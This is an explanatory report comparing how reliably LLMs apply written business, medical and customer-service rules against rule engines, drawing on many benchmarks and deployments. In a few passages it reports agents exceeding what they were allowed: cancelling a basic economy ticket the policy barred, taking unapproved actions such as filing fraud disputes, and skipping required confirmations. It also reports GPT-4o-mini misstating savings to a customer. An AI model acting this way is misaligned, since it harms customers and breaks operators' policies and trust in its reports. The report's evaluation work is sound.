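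An accuracy of 90.7% means 86 errors, but the error rates account for only 34. The two measures may treat "review", the filter's third possible answer, differently, but the paper does not explain the gap. Going by the error rates, the filter let through 14 more sensitive messages with the JSON rules than with the prose rules and blocked 10 fewer harmless ones, so JSON made it more lenient but only slightly less accurate. A company worried about leaks would still prefer the prose rules, though stricter JSON rules might give the same result.

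Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, took more care to keep the content the same. Pereira stored each code-quality requirement, such as readability or error handling, as a single set of fields and produced both a paragraph and a JSON version from it. GPT-5.4 then solved 164 short Python problems under four requirements, with ten wordings of each version.

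The share of correct solutions differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between prose and JSON. On a stricter set of tests, the largest gap was 2.4 points, for error handling, where JSON did better. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Content had a larger effect in at least one case. Replacing a one-line instruction to handle errors with the detailed prose version lowered the pass rate on the stricter tests from 81.0% to 76.0%, probably because the extra error handling conflicted with the outputs the tests expected.

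This null result is weaker evidence about decision rules than the careful matching suggests. The tests checked whether each function returned the right values, but the requirements concerned other qualities of the code. A model that ignores the rules in a refund decision gets the answer wrong, whereas GPT-5.4 could have ignored these requirements and still scored well, since it solved 94.5% of the problems without them in the prompt. The tests would therefore not necessarily show whether one form made the requirements easier to follow.

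### Lists, tables and flowcharts

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five LLMs between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words, and presented each set of rules as a formatted list, plain text, prose and a table. No layout was reliably best across the models, although one Qwen model did better with plain text. By 80 rules, no model followed every rule in any response, regardless of layout. These rules all applied at the same time, however, whereas a reader of a decision table usually has to find the one row that fits.

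Layout mattered more when the models had to recall facts from very long documents. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 percentage points between the best and worst layouts. The best layout depended on the model and the length of the document, so Eliav's results do not favour tables in general. The shop's four refund rules are far too short to have this problem.

Results from *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the best format depends on the model. The paper tested LLMs on the same workflows written as text, pseudo-code and flowcharts. GPT-4 converted the text into the other two formats, and people checked the results. GPT-4o completed 41.7% of simulated conversations with text, 43.2% with pseudo-code and 42.7% with flowcharts. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 37.0% with text and 31.3% with pseudo-code. Both models are now long out of date.

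### When a rule begins with "if"

The wording of a single sentence can also affect whether an LLM follows it. Software developers often put standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one instruction to such files for 86 programming tasks. It told the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" in every Python function that it added or changed. They tried four wordings and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment:

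| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: add the comment to "every Python function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment" | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% |

Two open-weight models, running in different agent software, followed the instruction in at most about a fifth of sessions, regardless of wording. Conditional wording did worse than both direct versions in every combination of model and software where wording made a significant difference.

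The experiment compares two ways of phrasing one conditional rule, so it does not show that conditional rules are harder to follow than unconditional ones. The direct instruction has a condition too, since it applies only to functions that the agent adds or changes. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook "if" instructions because they must first judge whether the condition holds, but the direct wording requires the same judgement. The result therefore does not count against decision rules simply because they are all conditionals, such as a rule that "store credit" is the right outcome only if the item is opened and the return falls in the right period.

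The content matches closely, but each style is represented by only one sentence, so the difference may come from those particular sentences rather than the style. The task also differs from deciding a refund, because the agent had to remember a side instruction while writing software. McMillan (2026) used a similar marker in 1,650 sessions in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* and found that agents tended to omit it more often as they wrote more functions. File length, the instruction's position, splitting the instructions across files and adding a contradictory instruction made no detectable difference. In a refund decision, applying the rule is the main task, so forgetting it is less likely than misreading the case or choosing the wrong rule.

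The result suggests a simple experiment for anyone writing rules as prose. A shop could replace "If an opened item comes back on days 15 to 30, give store credit" with "Give store credit for every opened item that comes back on days 15 to 30", which has the same condition and outcome. The LLM would still have to work out which of the four refund rules fits the case, which the AGENTS.md study did not test because it used a single instruction. Rewriting the rule as "Never give a full refund for an opened item after day 14" would be riskier, because Sonnet 5 followed the study's instruction least often when it was worded as a prohibition, and this version doesn't mention store credit.

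## How accurately and consistently models apply rules they read

A shop that has settled the wording of its refund policy still needs to know how often an LLM will apply it correctly. It also needs to know whether customers with the same problem will get the same answer, and an average accuracy does not reveal that. Consistency can mean several things:

- The same input gets the same answer every time, however often the shop submits it.
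- The same case gets the same answer in different words. Nothing should change if the customer writes "the box is open" instead of "I opened the box", or if the prompt mentions store credit before full refunds.
- Like cases get like answers. Suppose two customers return opened items on day 20, one politing asking about headphones and the other angrily complaining about a kettle. The policy mentions neither tone nor product, so both should get store credit.

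*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls stability across repeated runs "consistency" and stability under changed wording "robustness". Neither implies accuracy. For example, an LLM that refuses every return is perfectly consistent, even if it should have accepted most of them.

### Getting it right every time

The measure pass^k combines accuracy and consistency by taking the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all of k attempts. Pass@k instead counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works, but not a customer who gets only one decision.

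Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent. Its chance of four successes in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the same 90% average can then give a higher pass^4:

| How the 90% average arises | pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 66% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 70% |
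| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% |

If attempts are independent, an agent that averages 90% has a pass^4 of at least 66%. The agent in the last row is completely consistent. Its failures are the easiest to manage because the shop can find the tasks that always fail and send them to staff.

Models can rank differently when they are scored on consistency. On the practice leaderboard of CAR-bench, a benchmark for LLM agents, GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 per attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. When scored on consistency over three attempts, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.53 and Opus 4.6 to 0.58.

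### A rule set that GPT-5.5 could not apply

Two researchers at the software company SAP tested whether LLMs could tell if a sales database obeyed its own rules. Klein and Hoffart (2026), in *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct*, used a database of customers, orders and order items with four kinds of rule:

- Every order must belong to an existing customer, and every item to an existing order.
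- An order has 1 to 20 items, and a customer has at most three open orders.
- Totals must follow a formula that includes discounts and tax.
- An order's status may change only in permitted ways, such as from "pending" to "shipped".

The LLMs received the data, the schema (a description of the tables), the trigger code that enforces the status rule, and the rule tables. Of the 100 databases, 50 were legal and 50 broke one rule each. GPT-5.5 rejected all 50 legal databases, and did the same when given more reasoning effort and when allowed to run its own database queries. Kimi-K2.6 accepted two. A simple classifier scored 100% using the results of seven short queries that Klein and Hoffart derived from the rules.

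GPT-5.5 was therefore consistent across three set-ups and wrong about every legal database. A single misunderstanding could have caused this. Each order has a field for its previous status. A new order has no previous status, so this system fills the field with "pending", and the order appears to have moved from "pending" to "pending". A reader who does not know this convention will conclude that every new order breaks the status rule, and one such order is enough to make a whole database look illegal.

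The errors fit this explanation. At high effort, GPT-5.5 gave a forbidden status change as its reason for rejecting every legal database. Klein and Hoffart also report that it misstated this convention when writing queries. Their own list of rules includes the convention. If the files in the prompt stated it as clearly, GPT-5.5 misread a rule; otherwise, it lacked a fact that the people who wrote the seven queries had. The follow-up tests varied effort, output budget and access to queries, but did not add a sentence explaining the convention.

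The convention cannot explain all the errors, since GPT-5.5 with the query tool also scored 0 out of 17 on checks of the price formula. Klein and Hoffart blame incomplete queries more than faulty arithmetic, because GPT-5.5 often queried the right tables without testing the right condition.

The form of the question also makes the test severe, because an LLM has to clear every row of a database to accept it. An LLM that wrongly flagged 1% of orders would accept a legal database of 200 orders only 13% of the time.

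### A rule set that GPT-6 Astra applied almost perfectly

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from tests in September and October 2026. It has eight scenarios in which an application needs new decisions as events unfold, such as a support call or work at an assembly station. At each of 60 moments in a scenario, the LLM receives the rules in plain text, everything that has happened so far, and six or seven multiple-choice questions. A program applies the same rules to produce the reference answers.

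In one support call, a rule requires the agent to return to a customer who has been on hold for at least four time steps. The customer has been on hold since step 29, so the right answer changes from "wait" to "return" at step 33. At step 29 the agent remarks that the customer "has waited long enough already", which the rules do not count as a fact. Jev, a commercial model built for fast decisions, answered "return" from step 29 on. The three GPT models that Lin and Wang ran at low effort did not answer "return" until step 33.

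Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra matched the reference decision in 1,438 of 1,440 evaluations. A decision counted only if every answer the application needed was right. These are the results when response time does not count:

| Model and reasoning effort | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 81.9% |
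| Jev | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 43.5% |

Always giving the most common decision in each scenario would score 14.8%. Astra's two errors came at different moments, so it was correct in all three runs at 478 of the 480 moments (its pass^3 score). It used reasoning in only 80 of its 1,440 responses. Astra typically took more than two seconds to answer. That delay is acceptable for a refund, but it was a problem in a simulation with events arriving at various speeds, where the decision in force was correct only about half the time.

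The scenarios also give some evidence on whether models decide similar cases the same way. At 295 of the 472 steps from one moment to the next, the right decision stays the same although new evidence arrives, such as background speech or an unrelated message. Astra scored almost perfectly, so these details almost never changed its decision. But the scenarios do not vary customers' names or backgrounds, so they don't test whether an LLM treats different people alike.

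The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause:

| | SAP database test | StreamDecisionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known model tested | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Scope of one answer | A whole database | One moment in one task |
| Where the rules are | Schema, trigger code and tables | Plain text beside the facts |
| Question | Is any rule broken, and which? | Six or seven separate choices |
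| Gaps in the rules | An easily missed convention | Three ambiguities fixed before Astra's test |

The last row may matter most. Before testing Astra, Lin and Wang had LLM agents work out the answers for six of the eight scenarios from the public rules alone. Comparing the rules with the reference program exposed three ambiguities, which affected 16 moments. Lin and Wang resolved them by adding a sentence to the rules for each affected group of scenarios. Most companies' policies have never had such a review. Running Astra on the SAP databases, with and without a sentence about new orders, would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the missing explanation.

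### Policies that take many steps to follow

In customer service, an agent has to find the facts as well as apply the rules. τ²-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra, simulates this by giving the agent a policy, a customer played by another LLM, and tools to look up and change records. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page reports ongoing tests of many models on the airline tasks. In the snapshot of 3 December 2026, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0%, and the top 39 entries all scored at least 75%.

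Some of the remaining failures come from the test. The grader compares the final database with a reference and searches the agent's messages for exact text, so "$23,552.50" fails when the expected text is "23553". The simulated customer sometimes ends a conversation too early. Tasks where the right response is to refuse are too easy to pass, because an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

OpenRouter's examples also include a real inconsistency. A customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket that the policy barred the agent from cancelling. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, refused in one run, but in another it looked at the same booking, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund.

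An agent can produce a correct final record and still violate the policy, for example by skipping a required confirmation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured correct outcomes and policy compliance separately for five Qwen models on τ²-bench. An LLM judge found a policy violation in 9.7% of conversations, with rates of about 15% for the two smallest models and between 5% and 8% for the other three. When the researchers put software checks in front of the tools, the most common reason for blocking a call was that the agent lacked authority, often because the customer had not confirmed a change.

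Those rates are rough because the judge was one of the five models and graded its own conversations. Policy compliance is hard even for people to judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators of τ²-bench conversations agreed on compliance only 65% to 74% of the time. No automatic evaluator beat a baseline that labelled every conversation compliant.

Sierra has since added a harder domain, τ-Banking, whose policy is spread over 698 documents. The average task needs information from about 19 of them and nine to ten tool calls. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* report, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of tasks per attempt in March 2026 and 9.3% in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%, respectively. These figures imply that when GPT-5.5 completed a task once, it had about a 55% chance of also completing it in three further attempts, compared with 36%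 for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists a newer leader, Qwen3.8 Max, at 51.3% per attempt.

Searching is only part of the difficulty, since the best score was still only about 40% when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents in March. Policies in this domain interact, so if a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, for example, the agent must work out which to do first. Sierra also found that many models completed the right actions and then took others that the customer had not approved, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a card.

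### Skipped checks in MANTRA

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, May 2026) examined which steps agents get wrong. GPT-5.4 turned written manuals into 285 tasks with checks on the agent's tool calls. It also wrote a separate formal model of each procedure, and a logic solver looked for contradictions between the formal model and the checks. Anand and colleagues then inspected the remaining tasks and removed faulty checks, such as one that accepted only a single spelling of an address.

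Six mostly small models attempted every task five times. The results table has a labelling problem. Its percentages for "retail", for example, correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if there were 57, which is the number that the paper gives elsewhere for airline. Five of the six domains have this mismatch. Telecom, with 31 tasks, does not, and its percentages convert to these counts for five of the models:

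| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.8% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemma4 8.0B | 53.5% | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20.9B | 48.4% | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8.2B | 40.0% | 9 | 7 | 15 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent model. It got the same result in all five attempts on 27 of the 31 tasks, succeeding every time on 14 and failing every time on 13. Its overall success rate was 49.7%, so if all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded five times in a row on only about one of them. Its failures therefore depended much more on the task than on luck.

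In 58% of the failed checks across all domains, the agent never made a required tool call. In another 18%, it left out a call that an ordering rule depended on. Only 2% involved the right calls in the wrong order. The missing calls were mostly lookups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that was no longer open to changes. In each of five attempts, Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups and changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to change it every time.

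These agents may have understood the rules. An agent that never looks up an order's status can't tell whether a rule's condition is met, however clearly the manual states that condition. SOPBench catches the same fault by requiring agents to make certain checks before acting.

### Rewording and reordering

Rewording a rule can stop an LLM from applying it, even if the LLM applied the original wording fairly well. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter model read records of customer-service conversations and judged whether the agent had broken a policy. One measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a violation a higher suspicion score than a compliant conversation, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. For a retail rule about cancelling orders, AUC was 0.750 with one wording and 0.500 with a paraphrase. With the paraphrase, the model gave the same suspicion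 score to all 152 retail conversations, 22 of which contained a violation. The other paraphrased rules did not fail like this and had an average AUC of at least 0.827, so a test on a few rules could easily have missed the problem.

The order of the options matters too. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) studied models that return a probability for each option on a list. Despite the name, these are trained models, not decision models in the DMN sense. The tasks were to classify rows of data, find anomalies, and check claims against a table. One model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, always gave the same answer to identical requests, but reversing the options changed 23% of its row classifications and 12% of its verdicts on claims. At least 92% of the changed answers moved to the option now listed first.

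An organisation that tested this model only by repeating requests would find it perfectly consistent. Three other models of the same type, Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, were much steadier, changing 2% to 8% of row classifications when Zhang and colleagues renamed or reordered the options. Two ordinary open-weight LLMs changed 14% to 30%.

All the models were sensitive to the layout of the data. Writing a row as a list, sentences, JSON or a table instead of a bare series of values changed 12% to 21% of classifications. Overall accuracy often barely changed, because the affected cases were borderline ones that the models got right about as often as wrong.

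These figures probably overstate the risk for a refund policy, because the rows concerned questions that no rule settles, such as whether someone would donate blood again. Checking a claim against a table is closer to applying a rule, since the table usually determines the answer. In that task, changing the format or order altered 3% to 13% of verdicts. A shop can measure its own rate by running the same test cases with the outcomes in a different order and counting the decisions that change.

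### What makes a rule set hard to follow

A manual's length alone is a poor predictor of how accurately models apply its rules. The longest manual in MANTRA, 16,644 words on cabin safety, produced some of the higher scores, however the confusion over labels is resolved. Its tasks averaged fewer than three checks each, compared with four to six in most other domains. Anand and colleagues put more weight on the tools, which take up to 11 separate inputs in the airline domain. The number of requirements that apply to one case is probably a better predictor than length. That would also fit the failures of Eliav's models when 80 rules applied at once.

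The strongest models have little trouble with exceptions and priorities if the text spells them out. StreamDecisionBench has many of them, and Astra's only two errors involved the same rule, about which stage comes next after rework. Smaller models depend heavily on reasoning to apply such rules. Without it, Luna got 17.8% of decisions right in the software debugging scenarios, where many rules compete, and 65.0% in the support calls. With reasoning at low effort, Luna still made more errors near points where the right answer changes (11.2%) than elsewhere (4.6%). In the refund policy, the equivalent cases are those around days 14 and 30.

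Arithmetic is harder to assess because the clearest failure comes from an old model. In an OpenRouter example, GPT-4o-mini correctly downgraded five airline bookings but told the customer this had saved $14,965, when the correct figure was $23,553. StreamDecisionBench requires little more than subtraction and comparison, so Astra's score does not show how it would handle a long price formula. Ordinary software can do that calculation in any of the four arrangements.

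The best models still often fail many-step tasks. The clearest evidence is τ-Banking, where the bank's policy fills hundreds of documents. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* announcement calls reliable customer service "table stakes now". That may be fair for the older domains, where Sierra reports that leading models routinely exceed 80%, but not for τ-Banking.

Unstated conventions are the feature that a better model is least likely to overcome, because the prompt may not contain the missing information. Even the refund policy does not say whether the day of purchase is day 0 or day 1. If the shop counts from 0 and the LLM counts from 1, a customer who returns an opened item on the shop's day 14 will get store credit instead of a full refund. The LLM could make this mistake for every such customer, in every run and however they word their request, and no consistency test would detect it.

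## Letting a rule engine make the decision

A shop can settle whether the day of purchase is day 0 or day 1 by having software count the days. In engine execution, software applies the whole refund policy, and the LLM only reads the customer's message and writes the reply.

### From a message to a decision and back

For the customer who opened her headphones and wants her money back after 20 days, a careful version of the pipeline has five steps:

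1. The shop's software finds the order and counts the days since purchase, without using the LLM.
2. The LLM reads the message and fills in the field "item opened", which accepts only true, false or unknown. It also copies out the words that support its answer.
3. Software checks that the value is one of those three and that the copied words occur in the message.
4. The engine evaluates the table and returns "store credit".
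5. The LLM writes the reply, and software checks that the reply states this outcome.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* describes the checks in steps 3 and 5. Checking the quotation stops an LLM from citing words the customer never wrote, but not from misreading the words it cites. If the customer writes "I never opened the box", the LLM could answer "true" and quote "opened the box", which occurs word for word. The check can also be too strict for a weak LLM. With one 8-billion-parameter model, it rejected correct values, and extraction accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

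The check on the reply has a similar weakness if it only looks for the name of the outcome. "We can't offer store credit, so here is a full refund" contains the words "store credit" and would pass. For amounts of money, *Hybrid AI Patterns* proposes a safer design in which the LLM writes the text around a gap without seeing the amount, and software inserts the figure.

If the LLM answers "unknown", the shop has to ask the customer about the box only when the table needs the value, as it does on day 20.

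### Why the same message can still get two answers

The engine repeats its outcome only when the input values are the same, and *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) points out that some of those values may be noisy. If the LLM processes the same message twice and records the box as opened the first time but unopened the second, the outcome changes from store credit to a full refund.

Small reading errors add up when a decision needs many inputs. Suppose there are eight inputs, the LLM reads each one correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all eight are right is 0.98^8, or about 85%, so about one case in seven reaches the engine with at least one wrong value. To get all eight right in 98% of cases, the LLM would have to read each input correctly about 99.75% of the time.

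The result depends somewhat on the assumption that errors are independent. All eight inputs would be right in 84% of cases if no case ever contained two errors, and in 98% if the errors always occurred together. A confusing message probably causes several errors at once, so a real system should do a little better than 85%.

A wrong input does not always change the decision, either. In the refund table, the state of the box matters only from day 15 to day 30. If returns were spread evenly over days 0 to 30, misreading the state of the box would change the outcome on 16 of the 31 days. Counting one day too many would matter only for opened items on day 14 and for all items on day 30. So if the rules are right and the reply is accurate, at least 85% of decisions are correct, and the actual share depends on how often the wrong values change the outcome.

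### Improving the inputs

Comparing answers from several LLMs can catch reading errors, but not when they all make the same mistake. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) encodes the Dutch rules for undoing transactions that harm a bankrupt debtor's creditors in Catala, a programming language for legislation, and uses LLMs to decide whether each legal criterion holds. In one court case, all three LLMs concluded that nobody had proved the debtor knew of the harm, even with five earlier judgments to consult. The program therefore wrongly let the transaction stand, and a majority vote would have done the same. The LLMs had decided the hard part of the case, whether the debtor knew, and passed it to the program as a single true-or-false value.

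Another option is to let staff correct the inputs. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pricing system at a Chinese tourism company, where 97% of orders arrive as screenshots of chat messages. An LLM turns each order into a form that staff can edit, then picks the branch of the pricing policy that applies, and software calculates the price. Nearly half of orders need manual changes to the list of items before the company can quote a price, partly because the itinerary has changed since the first message. Even so, the time per order fell from about ten minutes to under two, and the order team shrank from 15–20 people to three.

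Ordinary software can sometimes read the inputs better than an LLM. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) compared the two on 400 synthetic maintenance records for a rice-processing plant. When the LLM could overrule handwritten extraction rules, correct diagnoses fell from 23 to 21 out of 28. The LLM had often accepted the label "preventive" and treated real breakdowns as planned work. Raj then let the LLM fill in only some of the blank fields and flag disagreements for staff to review. The test favours the handwritten rules, because Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the program that generated the records.

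### Long interviews and long lists

*Hybrid AI Patterns* reports several comparisons between an LLM that applies rules from its prompt and an LLM paired with a rule engine. One used synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. In the paired version, the rules determined each question and the final result, while LLMs phrased the questions and judged whether the answers met the criteria. The paired version was right in all 770 runs. The LLM alone did about as well up to 48 questions, with at least 58 of 60 runs correct at each length, but fell to 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe.

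The engine gave no such advantage in a test of telephone triage with 14 simulated callers. The LLM alone was right in 274 of 280 runs, and the LLM paired with the engine in 243. Records of the paired system's individual judgements showed that all its errors had one cause, in the step that judged callers' answers. After the researchers corrected that step, the paired system was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. That was level with the LLM alone, so the engine's benefit was that people could find the cause of the errors and fix it in one place.

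Rule engines are also useful for questions that cover many cases. Given a portfolio of 100 agreements, an LLM at low reasoning effort answered questions about single agreements correctly but failed all six questions that asked for a complete list. When the LLM first extracted the facts and a rule engine compiled the lists, the two together answered all ten test questions correctly. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, while asking the LLM directly cost 1.2 cents per question, so on cost alone extraction pays off after about 36 questions. For a simple review of five documents, the LLM alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than half as much as the LLM with the engine.

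### MedDEx and the lung cancer guidelines

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* gives a more detailed comparison in medicine. Its system, MedDEx, has an LLM read a patient's record, software choose the treatment scenario, and the LLM write a treatment plan from the guideline for that scenario. For lung cancer there are nine scenarios. The software checks their conditions from top to bottom and stops at the first match, like a decision table with the First hit policy:

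| F | Condition | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant spread, driver mutation, progression after earlier treatment | Advanced with driver mutation, later treatment |
| 2 | Distant spread, driver mutation | Advanced with driver mutation, first treatment |
| 3 | Distant spread limited to five lesions, first treatment | Limited spread |
| 4 | Distant spread, progression after earlier treatment | Advanced without driver mutation, later treatment |
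| 5 | Distant spread | Advanced without driver mutation, first treatment |
| 6 | No distant spread, tumour surgically removed | Treatment after surgery |
| 7 | No distant spread, stage N3 | Locally advanced, inoperable |
| 8 | No distant spread, stage N2, T3 or T4 | Possibly operable |
| 9 | No distant spread | Operable |

A driver mutation is a genetic change that helps the cancer grow and that some drugs can target. The cancer's stage has three parts: T describes the tumour, N the nearby lymph nodes, and M whether the cancer has spread to distant sites. The LLM extracts evidence such as the tumour's size, and software uses that evidence to determine the stage.

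One patient had a 1.8 cm tumour that surgeons had already removed, cancer in one lymph node, and a driver mutation. Rows 1 to 5 all require distant spread, so row 6 is the first match. The LLM then recommended the same drug as the patient's clinician. If the LLM had missed the lymph node, row 6 would still have matched.

The order of the rows creates some risk because row 5, as printed, requires only distant spread. A patient whose mutation status is unknown would therefore get the scenario for patients without a driver mutation. The LLM that writes the plan can at least detect that the status is unknown.

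To compare the engine with prompts, the researchers gave both the same extracted patient data and the correct stage. They then measured how often each chose the reference scenario, and how often it at least chose the right broader group of scenarios. Each prompt in the table builds on the one above it:

| What chose the scenario | Exact scenario | Broader group | Exact, no distant spread | Exact, distant spread |
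|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Plus the entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Plus chain of thought | 58.3% | 94.2% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Plus nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Engine | 79.9% | 94.2% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The best prompt was 20.4 points behind the engine on the exact scenario. But with chain-of-thought prompting, the LLM chose the right group as often as the engine did, so it fell behind on the finer distinctions. Judging by the figures, just under half of the patients had distant spread, and they account for about 18 of the 20 points. Their scenario depends on a combination of mutation, earlier treatment, progression and number of lesions. For everyone else, the engine led by only about four points.

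The engine applies its rules exactly, so its 20% disagreement must have other causes. The LLM may have extracted the wrong facts, or the reference scenario may be wrong. A program, rather than a clinician, inferred those scenarios from the diagnosis and treatment keywords in clinicians' written plans, and a clinician can have good reasons to depart from a guideline. The percentages therefore measure agreement with inferred labels and only approximate how often the decisions are correct.

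A further test left the engine unchanged and made its inputs worse step by step. Here the system had to determine the stage itself:

| Inputs to the engine | Exact scenario | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.0% | 78.9% |
| Without the software that calculates the stage | 65.3% | 77.9% |
| Also without a separate LLM call for staging | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| Also with free text instead of typed patient data | 24.7% | 59.6% |

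Agreement fell by 42.3 points, 29.8 of them from replacing typed values with free text. A rule engine with vague inputs can do worse than an LLM with good ones.

The staging results also fit the earlier calculation about input errors. With one of the models, the full system got T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. If those errors were independent, all three would be right in 25% of cases, close to the measured 26.9%. The system still chose the reference scenario in 67.0% of cases, because the nine conditions don't depend on most of the detail in the stage.

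Much of the engine's advantage disappeared by the time the LLM had written the treatment plan. Replacing the engine with an LLM that chose the scenario lowered agreement with clinicians' plans by only 4.7 points, from 65.5. Giving the writing LLM all nine guidelines instead of the selected one lowered it by 15.7 points. Narrowing the LLM's reading to one guideline mattered more to the final plan than whether the engine or an LLM made the selection.

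Results on two other medical benchmarks suggest that a rule engine helps most when the rules settle the answer. With the model Qwen3-8B, MedDEx reached 96.3% agreement on one benchmark, compared with 83.7% for the best method in which LLMs applied the guideline. On the other, where the rules often left several options open, MedDEx scored 69.7% and the best LLM-applied method scored 69.4%.

MedDEx tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra helped write the rules but was not included in the comparison. Astra applied written rules well in StreamDecisionBench, so prompting it might close much of the 20-point gap.

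### Compiled rules at a logistics company

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 22 days of use at SF Express, a Chinese logistics company. Auditors there approve or reject appeals against the company's decisions about who is liable for damaged parcels. The researchers recorded two expert auditors at work, had an LLM draft rules from the recordings, and corrected the rules over eight rounds. They also developed a 1,193-line Python program that applies the rules to data from the company's systems. The program calls no LLM while it runs, so this tests applying rules without the extraction step.

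These are the results on the main test set of 993 appeals:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of rejections found |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every appeal | 74.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without the rules | 43.8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules in its prompt | 69.8% | 12% |
| Compiled rules | 79.6% | 39% |

The prompt with the rules did worse than approving everything. The compiled rules did better but still missed most of the appeals that auditors rejected.

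Zha and colleagues call the 9.8-point gap between prompt and program a "form-and-engineering bundle", because the program is not a direct translation of the prompt. During the deployment, they added rules for new patterns and a default that approves any appeal without decisive evidence. That default suits a company whose auditors approve about three-quarters of appeals. The program also lacks the prompt's rule that rejects an appeal if it offers no new evidence against an earlier audit finding. An information-matched comparison would need the same rules and default in both versions.

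The main test set also overstates the program's accuracy, because the team had used those appeals to develop it. On 1,462 appeals from just before the deployment, the program scored 77.3%, while approving every appeal would have scored 76.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Auditors also saw the system's advice before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it and so raised its measured accuracy.

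A smaller held-out set of 139 appeals reversed the ranking:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compiled rules | 74.1% |
| Approve every appeal | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules in its prompt | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without the rules | 82.7% |

The program wrongly approved 23 of these appeals. Prompts with refined rules caught 22 of them, typically by using a rule the program lacks, about earlier audit findings. The mix of cases also differed, with disputes about poor cushioning making up 10.8% of this set but only 1.6% of the main one. Opus without the rules scored almost 39 points higher here than on the main set, so either the cases or the information it received about them must have differed greatly. Together, the two tests show that this program suited the company's usual appeals, but they don't show that code is better than a prompt in general.

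### Passing unresolved cases to the model

A common design lets rules handle the clear cases and sends the rest to an LLM. The SF Express program contained such a fallback, but it never ran because the default approved every unresolved appeal first. Zha and colleagues removed the default so that Claude Opus 4.6 would decide those appeals:

| Test set | Share passed to the LLM | Accuracy with the default | Accuracy with the LLM |
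|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 13.3% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| Before the deployment | 15.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| Most recent week | 19.7% | 76.8% | 72.5% |

Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points because the LLM rejected too many appeals. On the main set it added 15 wrongful rejections and about ten errors overall, so it must have rejected only about five appeals correctly. When it departed from the default, it was wrong about three times out of four. (The paper's counts of wrongful rejections for the other two sets do not fit its accuracy figures, probably because two of the starting counts are swapped.)

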